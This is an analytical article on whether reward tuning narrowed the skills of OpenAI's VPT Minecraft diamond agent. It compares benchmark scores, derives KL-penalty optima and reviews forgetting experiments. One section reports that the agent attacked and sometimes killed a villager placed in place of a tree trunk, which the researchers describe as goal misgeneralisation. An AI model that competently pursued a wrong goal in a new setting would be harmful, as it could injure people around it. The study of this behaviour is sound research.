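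The count of 14 tasks up and 19 down is also weak evidence of a general decline. If each task were equally likely to favour either agent, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. Many of the differences are tiny, and if those of 0.05 or less count as ties, the diamond agent is ahead on nine tasks and behind on 17. That looks more like a general decline but still isn't statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

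The seeds capture only the variation between attempts by the same two networks. The comparison includes just one diamond agent, so it can't show how much results vary between training runs. A second agent trained on the same reward from the same clone might have kept more of the clone's fighting skill or shown no gain on cakes.

### Agents that nobody told what to do

Because the VPT agents take no instructions, they score well only when their default behaviour happens to suit the task. The clone's default behaviour suits navigation, where its mean of 0.75 is the highest of the four agents, slightly above the instructed agents STEVE-I (0.73) and GROOT (0.68). A player who wanders around a new world will often reach a forest or a village without looking for one. Building is less likely to happen by accident, and there the clone's mean is 0.11, compared with 0.37 for GROOT.

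The diamond agent's largest loss is thus in the category where default behaviour helps most. The fall shows that reward tuning changed what the agent does when left alone. It is much weaker evidence of how well the agent could reach a village if something prompted it to.

The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to use the agent as it is. An uninstructed agent that no longer explores is less useful for exploration, whatever skills remain in its weights.

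### A hundred tasks in two modes

Zheng and colleagues also released MCU-Turbo, a standard set of 80 atomic and 20 compositional tasks, each with a simple and a hard mode. They tested STEVE-I, JARVIS-VLA and both VPT agents on it. JARVIS-VLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, meaning it was pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output actions. It follows written instructions.

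| Agent | Receives instructions | Task progress, simple mode | Task progress, hard mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEVE-I | Yes | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| VPT (BC) | No | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| VPT (RL) | No | 25.9% | 21.0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | Yes | 25.6% | 20.9% |

The diamond agent scored 11% lower than the clone in simple mode and 9% lower in hard mode, compared with about 5% lower on the smaller set of 35 tasks. The smaller set may have favoured the diamond agent, because two of the five compositional tasks in it are making a crafting table and mining a diamond from scratch.

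The diamond agent also scored lower than the clone on the other five dimensions in both modes. The largest relative fall in simple mode was in recognising and correcting errors, from 11.8% to 8.8%. The same judge scored all six dimensions from the same videos, so these results are not independent confirmations.

MCU-Turbo is better evidence for a general decline because it covers more tasks, but its results have no error bars. If the difference between the two agents varies from task to task as much as it did on the smaller set, the standard error for 100 tasks is about 1.9 percentage points. The 3.2-point fall in simple mode would then be 1.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

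The fall is also smaller than the one caused by harder scenes. The clone scored 6.1 points lower in hard mode than in simple mode, almost twice the drop that reward tuning caused in simple mode.

### Human judges on SkillForge

The other direct comparison is older and does not depend on an automatic judge. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SkillForge, a set of 30 tasks in six groups: collecting, exploring, crafting, using tools, surviving and building. For every task, each agent produced ten videos of 600 frames, or about 30 seconds of play. Three experienced players did the same tasks for comparison.

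Fifteen students then made 1,500 comparisons between pairs of videos of the same task, using a ranking of outcomes written for that task. For the snow golem, for instance, the outcomes from worst to best were placing no blocks, placing one kind of block, placing both kinds, and finishing the golem.

Cai and colleagues turned the choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed to match players in online games. It represents each contestant's skill as a normal distribution with a starting mean of 25, then shifts the mean and narrows the spread as results come in. The number after each rating below is the final standard deviation.

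| Contestant | TrueSkill rating |
| --- | --- |
| Human players | 34.2 ± 1.0 |
| GROOT | 29.1 ± 0.9 |
| STEVE-1, visual instructions | 25.8 ± 0.8 |
| STEVE-1, text instructions | 24.6 ± 0.8 |
| VPT (BC) | 22.2 ± 0.8 |
| VPT (foundation) | 20.7 ± 0.8 |
| VPT (RL) | 19.2 ± 0.9 |

The clone leads the diamond agent by 3.0 points, about 2.5 times the combined uncertainty of the two ratings. With TrueSkill's standard settings, a gap that size means judges would prefer the clone's video about 69% of the time. This is stronger evidence of an overall decline than either set of MCU scores.

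SkillForge also includes the foundation model, which MCU leaves out. Cloning on early-game videos raised the foundation model's rating by 1.5 points, and reward tuning then lowered it by 3. Both rounds of tuning targeted a narrow part of the game, so narrow training alone does not seem to reduce breadth. But the foundation model is 1.5 points below the clone and 1.5 above the diamond agent, and each gap is only about 1.3 times its uncertainty, so the order within either pair could be due to chance. The cloning round was also much shorter than the reward tuning, and its videos of the first minutes in a new world suit 30-second tasks that begin in a fresh scene.

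Cai and colleagues think the clone outperformed the diamond agent because its early-game training made it better at exploring, which agrees with MCU's navigation scores. They also write that VPT (RL) "has thus lost the capability of most tasks outside diamond mining path", because the agent looks for trees wherever they place it. MCU's scores for cakes, clocks and snow golems do not fit so broad a claim, and looking for trees first does not show that the agent has lost the ability to do other tasks.

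Both benchmarks come from a group called CraftJarvis, and Zheng and colleagues took some of MCU's tasks from SkillForge. The agreement between the two benchmarks is therefore not a replication by an outside team. But people judged one and GPT-4o judged the other, so the clone's lead is unlikely to come only from a quirk of the automatic judge.

### Which models did the researchers compare?

A clone could outperform the diamond agent simply because it has more parameters, and OpenAI's largest clones are twice the agent's size. Zheng and colleagues do not give the sizes of the models they tested, and Cai and colleagues say only that the three VPT models have consistent architectures.

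The two agents were probably the same size. One model the MCU team hosts online, CraftJarvis' *MineStudio_VPT.bc_early_game_2x*, is a 994-megabyte file. At the usual four bytes per parameter, that comes to 248 million parameters, the same as the network Baker and colleagues used for RL.

There is also some doubt about which clone the team used. Zheng and colleagues describe VPT (BC) as fine-tuned on "refined early-game contractor data", but OpenAI used contractor recordings for its house-building clone, not for the early-game clone that the RL stage started from. If VPT (BC) on MCU were the house-building clone, the comparison would not isolate the effect of RL. The scores suggest that it was the early-game clone, because the house-building clone made so many crafting tables that it should have scored well above VPT (BC)'s 0.30 at making one from scratch.

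### Later tests of the same models

Later work confirms that the diamond agent is good at its target task. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes its behaviour as very consistent and gives success rates similar to OpenAI's. Researchers were still using it as a specialist in October 2026. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had it play ahead in a copy of the game and showed the resulting frames to a new agent, which learned by itself which actions would reproduce them. The new agent obtained its first diamonds after about 80 hours of play. Neither study compares the diamond agent's range of skills with the clone's.

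Wizwand's *Mine Blocks on MCU*, an online table of published benchmark results, gives 2025 success rates for mining tasks and lists both VPT models at 248 million parameters.

| Agent | Logs | Dirt | Stone | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPT (BC) | 15% | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| VPT (RL) | 5% | 35% | 25% | 22% |
| STEVE-1 | 20% | 35% | 54% | 36% |
| GROOT | 56% | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 80% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

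The fall from 29% to 22% is close to the fall in MCU's mining scores, from 0.33 to 0.25. Because these are success rates, the decline in mining does not depend on partial credit.

These results also cast doubt on how well MCU-Turbo ranks agents. JARVIS-VLA mined blocks four times as often as the diamond agent here, yet their MCU-Turbo scores are almost the same. JARVIS-VLA may be poor at the many other tasks MCU-Turbo covers, but generous partial credit could also narrow the gap between an agent that finishes tasks and one that only starts them. In Wizwand's *Combat Tasks on MCU Mini*, a similar table from 2026, an unspecified VPT model succeeds in 3.6% of combat tasks and the best agent, MAIN-VLA, in 49.3%. On MCU's own combat tasks, the two VPT models earned task-progress scores of 0.44 and 0.28. A success rate of a few percent suggests that the clone had much less fighting ability to lose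 than a score of 0.44 implies, though the two sets of tasks may differ.

The result for logs is the strangest. The diamond agent mined them in 5% of attempts, a third of the clone's rate, although logs were the first item in its reward. An agent that usually gets as far as an iron pickaxe in its own episodes can certainly chop wood, so the low rate must come from something about the test, such as the starting scene or the exact condition for success.

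## Did the agent lose those skills or stop using them?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning may have erased the diamond agent's skills for fighting or finding villages, or the agent may still have them but spend its time on something else. A suitable prompt can bring back unused skills, but the agent would need new training to recover lost ones.

For an agent without instructions, the success rate on a task is the chance that it attempts the task multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The benchmarks measure only the product. In this invented example, two very different changes halve the clone's score:

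| | Attempts the task | Succeeds when it tries | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Tuned agent, skill damaged | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Tuned agent, skill unused | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Real tuning could do some of each.

### Trees first

Because the diamond agent looks for trees first, Cai and colleagues inferred that it had lost most of its other skills. But that habit takes up much of each 30-second SkillForge video. Jucys and colleagues found that the agent normally chops four logs before it moves on. At 60 steps per log, chopping alone takes 12 of the 30 seconds, and the agent has to reach the tree first, so it would do badly at most other tasks even if it had kept every skill.

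The habit probably comes from the reward rather than a quirk of one training run. In *STEVE-1* (2023), Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues ran several of OpenAI's Minecraft models to generate training data. They noticed that the reward-tuned models all behaved much alike, even though one had started from the foundation model and another from the house-building clone.

Looking for trees does not explain every low score. It should help an agent find a forest, yet the diamond agent did much worse than the clone at that task on MCU, perhaps because it stops at the first tree and then digs down for stone. *MineDreamer* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses VPT (RL) as a baseline because, in suitable terrain, it travels further and collects more wood than either the foundation model or the clone. It could not do that if it had lost the ability to explore. How far it roams seems to depend on where it starts.

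### Diamond ore within reach

The clearest clue comes from two MCU tasks with the same goal. In one, Zheng and colleagues supply diamond ore and an iron pickaxe, so the agent only has to mine, while in the other it starts with nothing.

| Task | VPT (BC) | VPT (RL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mine diamond ore, tools supplied | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mine a diamond from scratch | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The diamond agent did worse than the clone when the ore and pickaxe were supplied, and better when it started from scratch. A fixed routine would produce this pattern. When the agent starts from scratch, the task requires every step of the routine, and each log and pickaxe can earn partial credit. When the ore and pickaxe are supplied, the same opening moves earn nothing and may lead the agent away from the ore.

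Losing the mining skill probably doesn't explain the 0.15, because the agent finds diamonds in almost 20% of its own episodes and has to mine them with an iron pickaxe. The clone never made even a wooden pickaxe in OpenAI's main tests, so its 0.30 from scratch must consist of partial credit.

Chance could account for much of the pattern. The diamond agent leads by 0.20 on one task and trails by 0.15 on the other, so its advantage differs by 0.35 between the tasks. If each score averages 30 runs, the standard error of that difference could be as high as 0.18, which would put the result just short of the usual threshold for significance. With fewer runs, the evidence would be weaker.

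The scene may also have been too unfamiliar. During reward tuning, the agent always started in a new world with no items, and it found diamonds only after making its own tools and digging deep underground. If MCU put the ore on open ground, the agent might not have recognised it. That would be a gap in its competence, even though it can still mine diamonds in the setting used for reward tuning.

Another possible explanation is that the agent doesn't use some skills because its short memory lacks the frames that usually come before them. It can look back over only 128 frames, about six seconds, during a task that takes minutes. Jucys and colleagues found that it attends mainly to the last three or four frames and to a few key frames further back, such as the one with the pop-up message for making a stone pickaxe. They speculate that these key frames help it recognise which stage of the task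 it has reached. The agent certainly needs its memory, since it barely managed to chop one log and crafted nothing when they reset that memory at every step. A benchmark that gives the agent an iron pickaxe does not supply the frames in which it would have made one.

Jucys and colleagues also tried something close to the MCU task. They gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. OpenAI's reward table gives about 21 times as much reward for a diamond as for a log. The agent chose the tree in the first trial and the ore in the second. Two trials are too few to show much, and the researchers present them as anecdotes, but they show that the agent doesn't always begin with a tree.

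In another experiment, the agent began with enough logs to make a crafting table. In most episodes, it crafted with those logs and carried on, so it can skip a step that has already been done for it. On the first try, however, it picked the logs up in its inventory, dropped them and went to find a tree. The researchers needed more than 500 episodes to record this again. The agent's behaviour is therefore better described as a strong default than a fixed routine, and the default may hold less well the further a scene departs from the agent's usual games.

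### A villager mistaken for a tree

Jucys and colleagues examined a single reward-tuned model with about 250 million parameters. They describe its training but don't give a file name. It makes diamond pickaxes in about 2% of episodes, which matches the diamond agent and rules out the run that OpenAI started from the foundation model, since that run never smelted iron.

Their best-known finding is that the agent can attack a villager as if it were a tree trunk. They replaced the trunk of a tree with a villager in brown clothes and used invisible blocks to keep the villager still under the leaves. The agent usually approached and punched the villager, and in about 30% of episodes it killed the villager, which takes around 20 punches. In ordinary villages, it sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves but stopped when they ran away. The researchers classify this as goal misgeneralisation,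 in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

The diamond agent's poor combat scores may reflect a change in what it treats as worth attacking, since it can still approach a living target and keep hitting it, at least when the target stands still and looks like a tree. But punching a trapped villager requires far less skill than killing a sheep that runs away or a skeleton that shoots back.

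A smaller experiment in the same study shows how an agent can stop using a skill that its weights still hold. The researchers recorded the activity in one layer of the network when the agent faced a tree, did the same for an empty field, and calculated the difference. When they subtracted three times this difference from that layer's activity during play, the agent did not punch a tree in front of it. Its weights had not changed, but it would have failed a benchmark test of chopping wood. When they added the difference instead, the agent punched thin air and could no longer reach goals it had reached before.

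The agent could also retain an alternative behaviour and almost never show it, because its default actions can be extremely likely. When it faces a tree at close range, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99% per step. At that level, the chance that it does anything else even once during the 60 steps needed to get a log is below 0.6%. Jucys and colleagues switched off 8,192 individual outputs inside the network, one at a time, and found that this changed the agent's actions only when it was already uncertain.

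None of this shows what the reward tuning did, because the study did not include the clone. Some of the odd behaviour may have existed before the tuning, or may be common to agents of this kind. For example, STEVE-1 spent several minutes demolishing a house when the researchers told it to chop trees near a village.

### Instructions for 60 dollars

STEVE-1 shows how much a VPT model can do once people can give it goals. Lifshitz and colleagues built it by adding a goal input to a VPT model and training it further with about $60 of rented computing power, roughly 1% of what the model had already cost to train.

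The method needs almost no written labels. The researchers took about a month of recorded play and picked moments at random, between 15 and 200 steps apart. MineCLIP, an existing model that matches Minecraft videos to text, converted the last 16 frames before each moment into a list of numbers. That list became the goal for all the steps leading up to that moment. The model learned by ordinary behaviour cloning to predict the player's actions from the screen and the goal. A second, small network, trained on 2,000 captioned clips plus automatically matched ones, translates written instructions into the same kind of list.

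Even after this training, the agent often ignored its goal and did what it would have done anyway. The researchers corrected for this with classifier-free guidance, a technique borrowed from image generators. At each step, they ran the network twice, with and without the goal, and combined the two sets of action scores:

$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\, f(\text{screen}, \text{goal}) - \lambda\, f(\text{screen})$$

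The formula amplifies whatever difference the goal makes. Suppose an agent can either chop or dig, and that it digs 10% of the time by default and 20% of the time when told to dig. With λ = 5, the odds of digging become (0.2/0.8)⁶ ÷ (0.1/0.9)⁵, or about 14 to 1, so the agent digs 94% of the time. In the actual tests, guidance increased the wood collected 15-fold and the dirt 7.5-fold, without changing the weights.

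Changing the prompt alone also made a large difference. The agent collected an average of 9.2 blocks when told "get dirt" and 26.7 when given a longer version that repeated the idea in several ways. When the researchers showed it only a clip of a tower, it almost never built one. When they prompted it to gather dirt first and then build the tower, it succeeded half the time. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the agent could not build towers.

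With written instructions, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt as the uninstructed early-game clone, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood. The clone's default behaviour therefore also failed to show much of what it could do, so reward tuning is not the only cause of unused skills.

But some of these gains may be new learning. To check, Lifshitz and colleagues gave the same training to a network with random weights. It became fairly good at collecting dirt but could not find and chop down trees. STEVE-1's tree-chopping must therefore draw on earlier training, but it could have learned to dig from the instruction data alone.

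### Which model did STEVE-1 start from?

Cai and colleagues state that STEVE-1 came from VPT (BC), but Zhou and colleagues state that it came from VPT (RL). If Zhou and colleagues are right, a reward-tuned model regained most of its breadth with little further training. On MCU's navigation tasks, STEVE-1 (listed there as STEVE-I) scored almost as high as the clone and well above the diamond agent.

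Lifshitz and colleagues compared four sets of starting weights, and their results make a reward-tuned start more plausible. They gave each set the same instruction training, 100 million frames long: the foundation model, the early-game clone, a reward-tuned model and the random network. The reward-tuned model generally performed best and seemed better at crafting and chopping trees. They attribute this to the massive amount of compute used in its RL stage.

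However, that model was probably not the diamond agent. Its file name, "rl-from-foundation-2x", suggests it came from the run that OpenAI started directly from the foundation model, without the early-game cloning stage.

The result is still evidence against the idea that reward tuning destroys a network's general abilities, because a model tuned on the diamond reward was at least as good a base for instruction training as the clone. But the main comparison covers only wood and dirt. The RL stage gave the agent practice at both, since wood earned reward and the agent digs through dirt to reach stone. The comparison leaves out beds, villages and fights, where the diamond agent's scores fell. It was also made only at the end of training, when a model could already have relearned a lost skill.

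### How to measure a lost skill

A decisive test would give the same instruction training to the diamond agent and to the early-game clone it came from, then measure how much training each needs to perform each skill on request. A random network would serve as a third starting point, to show what the skill costs to learn from nothing. If n is the number of frames needed to reach a fixed success rate, the loss for each skill is

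$$\text{loss} = \frac{n_{RL} - n_{BC}}{n_{random} - n_{BC}}$$

A value near 0 would mean the skill had survived reward tuning and only needed an instruction to bring it out. A value near 1 would mean the diamond agent had to learn it as if for the first time. If the clone needs 20 million frames to learn to fight a sheep reliably, the random network 100 million and the diamond agent 28 million, the loss is 0.1.

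The clone is essential to this calculation because the agent spends much of its training learning to follow instructions. In the STEVE-1 experiments, wood collection hardly improved until 60 million frames and then rose quickly, even though VPT models chop trees without any instruction. Without the clone for comparison, that delay would look as if the agent had forgotten how to collect wood.

A stricter version of this test would freeze the original network and train only the new goal input, which in STEVE-1 is a single linear layer. If the diamond agent then fought sheep on request, the skill would almost certainly have been in its weights already. Failure would be less conclusive, since training one layer may not be enough to bring out a skill that is there. Running the same test on the clone would show whether one layer is enough.

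Training five repeats from each of the three starting points would cost about $900 at Lifshitz and colleagues' 2023 price of $60 per run. The tests should count completed tasks, with no partial credit. The answer may well vary by skill, since earning the reward required constant digging and crafting but no sleeping in beds or fighting skeletons.

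## Why would maximising one reward weaken other skills?

Fine-tuning an agent to maximise one reward can make it stop using a skill or lose the skill. If chopping trees earns points and hunting earns none, an agent following the best policy will seldom hunt, even if it still can. It then gets little practice at hunting, while its training on trees keeps changing the weights that hunting depends on, so it can lose the ability to hunt.

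### The best policy when only trees pay

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Before tuning, it seeks trees with probability 0.5, explores with probability 0.3 and hunts with probability 0.2. Seeking trees earns one point and the other two actions earn nothing. Without a penalty, the best policy always seeks trees. With a KL penalty of weight β, in the order KL(new, old), training maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{old}(a)}$$

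where r(a) is the reward for action a. The probabilities must sum to 1. The usual method, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out step by step, is to add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative for each action to zero:

$$r(a) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{old}(a)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(a) gives

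$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{old}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_{old}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

The optimum is the old policy with each probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 1, the multiplier for trees is 2.72, so their weight rises from 0.5 to 1.36, while exploring and hunting stay at 0.3 and 0.2. After rescaling, the tree share is 1.36/1.86, or 0.73. At β = 0.2, the multiplier is 148 and the tree share is 0.993. Exploring and hunting keep their old ratio of three to two, but together they get less than 1%.

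OpenAI's Minecraft penalty used the opposite order, KL(old, new). The same steps then give

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{old}(a)}{\lambda - r(a)}$$

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which compares the two optima, points out that λ must be larger than the highest reward, since otherwise the formula would not give valid probabilities. The formula is not specific to fine-tuning: *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) derived it in an analysis of how search programs choose moves.

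When every reward is 0 or 1, λ drops out. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the old policy chose a paying action with probability q, the best new probability is

$$\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}$$

With q = 0.5, the two orders compare as follows. The two smaller weights are those at which OpenAI's fading penalty started and ended.

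| Penalty weight β | Trees, KL(new, old) | Other two actions, KL(new, old) | Trees, KL(old, new) | Other two actions, KL(old, new) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.910 | 0.090 |
| 0.027 | Almost 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.987 | 0.013 |

As β falls, the probability left for unrewarded actions shrinks roughly in proportion to β under KL(old, new), but exponentially in 1/β under KL(new, old). The order of the two policies therefore hardly matters at β = 1 but matters a great deal at β = 0.027.

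A KL(new, old) penalty keeps some probability on every action the old policy allowed, but that probability can be negligible. In the example with β at 0.027, an agent choosing 20 times a second would do something other than seek trees about once in 19 million years. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that these probabilities stay above zero and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few actions, which is true only in a technical sense.

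Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that the best strategy's share gets arbitrarily close to 1, despite the penalty, if the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β. In the example, the share reaches 99% when the gap is 4.6 times β under KL(new, old) and about 50 times β under KL(old, new). Their experiments on language models suggest that such narrowing can eventually hurt the rewarded task too. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all five standard training recipes they tried ended in a sudden fall in accuracy, including two with a divergence penalty.

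The tree example illustrates the formulas and is not a model of VPT, which was surely far from any optimum when training stopped.

### Is the objective or the reward to blame?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes the policy towards collapse, and that a KL penalty counteracts this without removing the cause. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the agent produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This would help an agent with several rewarded activities, but the agent in the tree example would still stop exploring and hunting, because neither is rewarded.

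A result in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the reward is the cause instead. Maximising reward minus β·KL(new, old) is equivalent to moving the policy as close as possible to a fixed target, the old policy reweighted by e^(r/β). RL with this penalty therefore fits a target distribution, as cloning does, and the reward determines how narrow that target is. With a reward of β ln(p(a)/π_old(a)), the optimal policy would be whatever mixture p the developer wanted. For example, suppose the old policy chose trees 50% of the time, exploring 30% and hunting 20%. At β = 1, rewards of −0.41 for trees, 0.11 for exploring and 0.51 for hunting would lead the agent to do each a third of the time.

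Nobody could write such a reward for everything people do in Minecraft. But the result shows that RL need not narrow an agent's behaviour, and that the choice of reward affects the skills it ignores more than the choice between these objectives does.

### Skills that go without practice

The formulas above treat each probability as independently adjustable, but a neural network uses the same weights in every situation. Training changes those weights using only the situations the agent reaches. If the agent never meets a skeleton, neither the reward nor a penalty calculated on its own play depends on how it would respond to one. Training on trees can still change its response to skeletons, because both responses depend on the same weights.

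Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, using a game in which the policy has only two weights. The agent walks right from its home to an apple, then left to return. It sees one number, −c on the way out and +c on the way back. Its probability of going right is σ(w·o + b), where o is the number it sees, w and b are the weights, and σ converts any number into a probability. Pretraining covers only the walk home, so the agent starts fine-tuning knowing how to go left.

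How often the agent still goes left on the way home after learning the outward walk depends on c. Suppose each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the output. If c is 0.1, pretraining mostly lowers b, to about −3, and the agent goes left 95% of the time wherever it is. To learn the outward walk, it has to raise b to about +3, and then it goes left on the way home only 6% of the time. If c is 1, pretraining changes w and b equally, and the agent can learn the outward walk while still going left on the way home 95% of the time.

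In the experiments, forgetting was worse when c was small. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent then rarely got far enough to practise the walk home.

Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task into "close" situations, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" ones, which it reaches only after making progress. They describe two ways for an agent to forget its skills in the far part:

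- In a state coverage gap, the pretrained agent is good at the far part but has never learned the close part. It forgets the far part while it learns the close one.
- In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert and is fairly good at both parts. Its errors compound, so it seldom gets far, and its later skills decay while training corrects its early play.

They cite VPT as an example of pretraining that leads to an imperfect cloning gap. This fits Baker and colleagues' explanation of why the run without a KL penalty stalled.

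### Four ways to retain skills

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four methods of preventing this kind of forgetting.

| Method | What it does | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kickstarting | Penalises KL(old, new) | Situations the agent visits during fine-tuning |
| Cloning replay | Penalises KL(old, new) | Stored situations from pretraining |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Penalises changes to weights that mattered before | The weights themselves |
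| Episodic memory | Keeps old experience among the data for RL | Stored situations, actions and rewards |

Kickstarting and cloning replay differ only in where the situations s come from:

$$L_{kick} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\left[KL(\pi_{old}(s), \pi_\theta(s))\right] \qquad L_{replay} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[KL(\pi_{old}(s), \pi_\theta(s))\right]$$

where B is the store of old situations. OpenAI's penalty in the diamond run is a form of kickstarting. EWC adds

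$$L_{EWC} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_{old,i} - \theta_i)^2$$

where F_i, the Fisher information of weight i, measures how sensitive the old policy's outputs are to that weight. Weights with a low F_i can change almost freely.

Episodic memory works only with off-policy RL algorithms, which can learn from experience that a different policy produced. The researchers could therefore use it in only one of their three main environments.

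### NetHack: keeping a clone from falling apart

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, in which players fight monsters, look for food and solve puzzles. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a clone of AutoAscend, the best rule-based bot for the game. The clone had learned from 115 billion steps of the bot's play, yet it seldom left the first level, whereas the bot went much deeper. This difference in performance is an imperfect cloning gap. The researchers then trained the clone with RL to increase its game score.

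| Training | Score | Average dungeon level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clone before RL | 5,218 | Not given |
| RL from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain RL fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning replay | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

The clone lost seven-eighths of its score under plain fine-tuning, which left it slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. With kickstarting, the same RL algorithm doubled the clone's score, to about twice the previous record for a neural network playing this character. Forgetting may not explain all of the damage from plain fine-tuning, because its loss function included a small bonus for random behaviour, which the researchers removed when they used a retention method.

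Kickstarting probably did best because the clone already played much like the bot in the situations it reached, so its behaviour there was a good guide. As the agent got deeper into the dungeon, kickstarting's penalty began to cover the new levels too. That penalty also faded during training, as OpenAI's did, so the agent could eventually improve on the clone. The replay penalty stayed at full strength, which may have limited the agent's improvement.

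Sokoban, a part of the dungeon where the player pushes boxes onto targets, shows the weakness of kickstarting. The player earns nothing immediately, but finishing the puzzle unlocks valuable equipment. The researchers tested the skill by starting agents from 200 saved games in which the bot had just reached the puzzle. Cloning replay preserved the skill because the stored data included the puzzle throughout training. Kickstarting struggled because the agent never reached the puzzle early in training, so the penalty could not apply there.

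Both mechanisms could contribute here. Wołczyk and colleagues find it unsurprising that the agent loses the skill under plain fine-tuning, because it pursues strategies that bring reward sooner. But an agent that doesn't go to the puzzle also gets no practice at it. Kickstarting likewise provides no practice at skills the reward leads an agent away from, including sleeping in a bed in Minecraft.

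### Two tasks with an unfamiliar beginning

The other two environments had state coverage gaps. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses a series of rooms full of traps. The researchers pretrained an agent from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped sharply while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate started to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. With cloning replay or EWC, it stayed close to that level. But EWC's final game score was lower than plain fine-tuning's, probably because protecting the old weights also made new learning harder.

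In the third environment, a simulated robot arm had to do four jobs in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do the last two perfectly but not the first two. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from random weights. With cloning replay, the robot completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts. Episodic memory came second and EWC third.

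Replay suits a state coverage gap because it lets the agent learn the unfamiliar beginning of the task while rehearsing what comes later. Storing only 100 samples, instead of the usual 10,000, still gave good final performance, though the old skills dipped more at first. Kickstarting failed completely because, at the start of the task, it made the agent copy a policy that had never learned what to do there.

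A cloned policy with little spread in its actions can make this problem worse. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* describes an experiment in which the reference policy's average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. The researchers kept that average fixed and reduced only the spread of actions around it. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, training became unstable, and the agent learned slowly or not at all.

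Wołczyk and colleagues also varied the robot task to find out when forgetting occurs. They measured how much pretraining sped up learning of the two familiar jobs, on a scale where 0 means no benefit and 1 is the maximum. These are the results for pushing an object around a wall:

| Unfamiliar jobs that come first | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Cloning replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
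| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

A single unfamiliar job removed most of the benefit. When the familiar jobs came first, there was no forgetting, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods. This is strong evidence for the practice explanation because only the order of the jobs changed, while the robot, the jobs themselves and the RL algorithm stayed the same.

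### From the target task to breadth

In these experiments, forgetting hurt performance on the target task. Wołczyk and colleagues write that they are "solely" interested in that task and disregard performance on the pretraining tasks. Even the Sokoban puzzle matters to them because solving it helps the agent later in the game. Their results therefore do not show that fine-tuning with kickstarting or replay preserves a broad range of skills.

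Skills the target task doesn't require probably suffer more. The robot had to unplug the peg to finish its task, so it eventually had an incentive to relearn that skill after forgetting it. The diamond agent had no incentive to relearn skills that earned no reward. Its KL penalty also gave little direct protection in situations it seldom reached. The penalty may have helped indirectly by limiting how far the policy moved, since *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that how far a policy moves on a new task predicts how much it forgets elsewhere.

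The two mechanisms should cause different patterns of damage. The objective should suppress unrewarded behaviour even in familiar places, such as the surface of a new world, where every diamond episode began. Lack of practice should do most harm in situations the agent rarely met. Sheep are common in daylight, while zombies mainly come out at night, which begins about ten minutes into a new Minecraft world, just as the agent's episodes ended. The agent could also have met zombies in caves. On the MCU benchmark, its scores against sheep and zombies both fell by 0.20, so the combat results do not favour either explanation.

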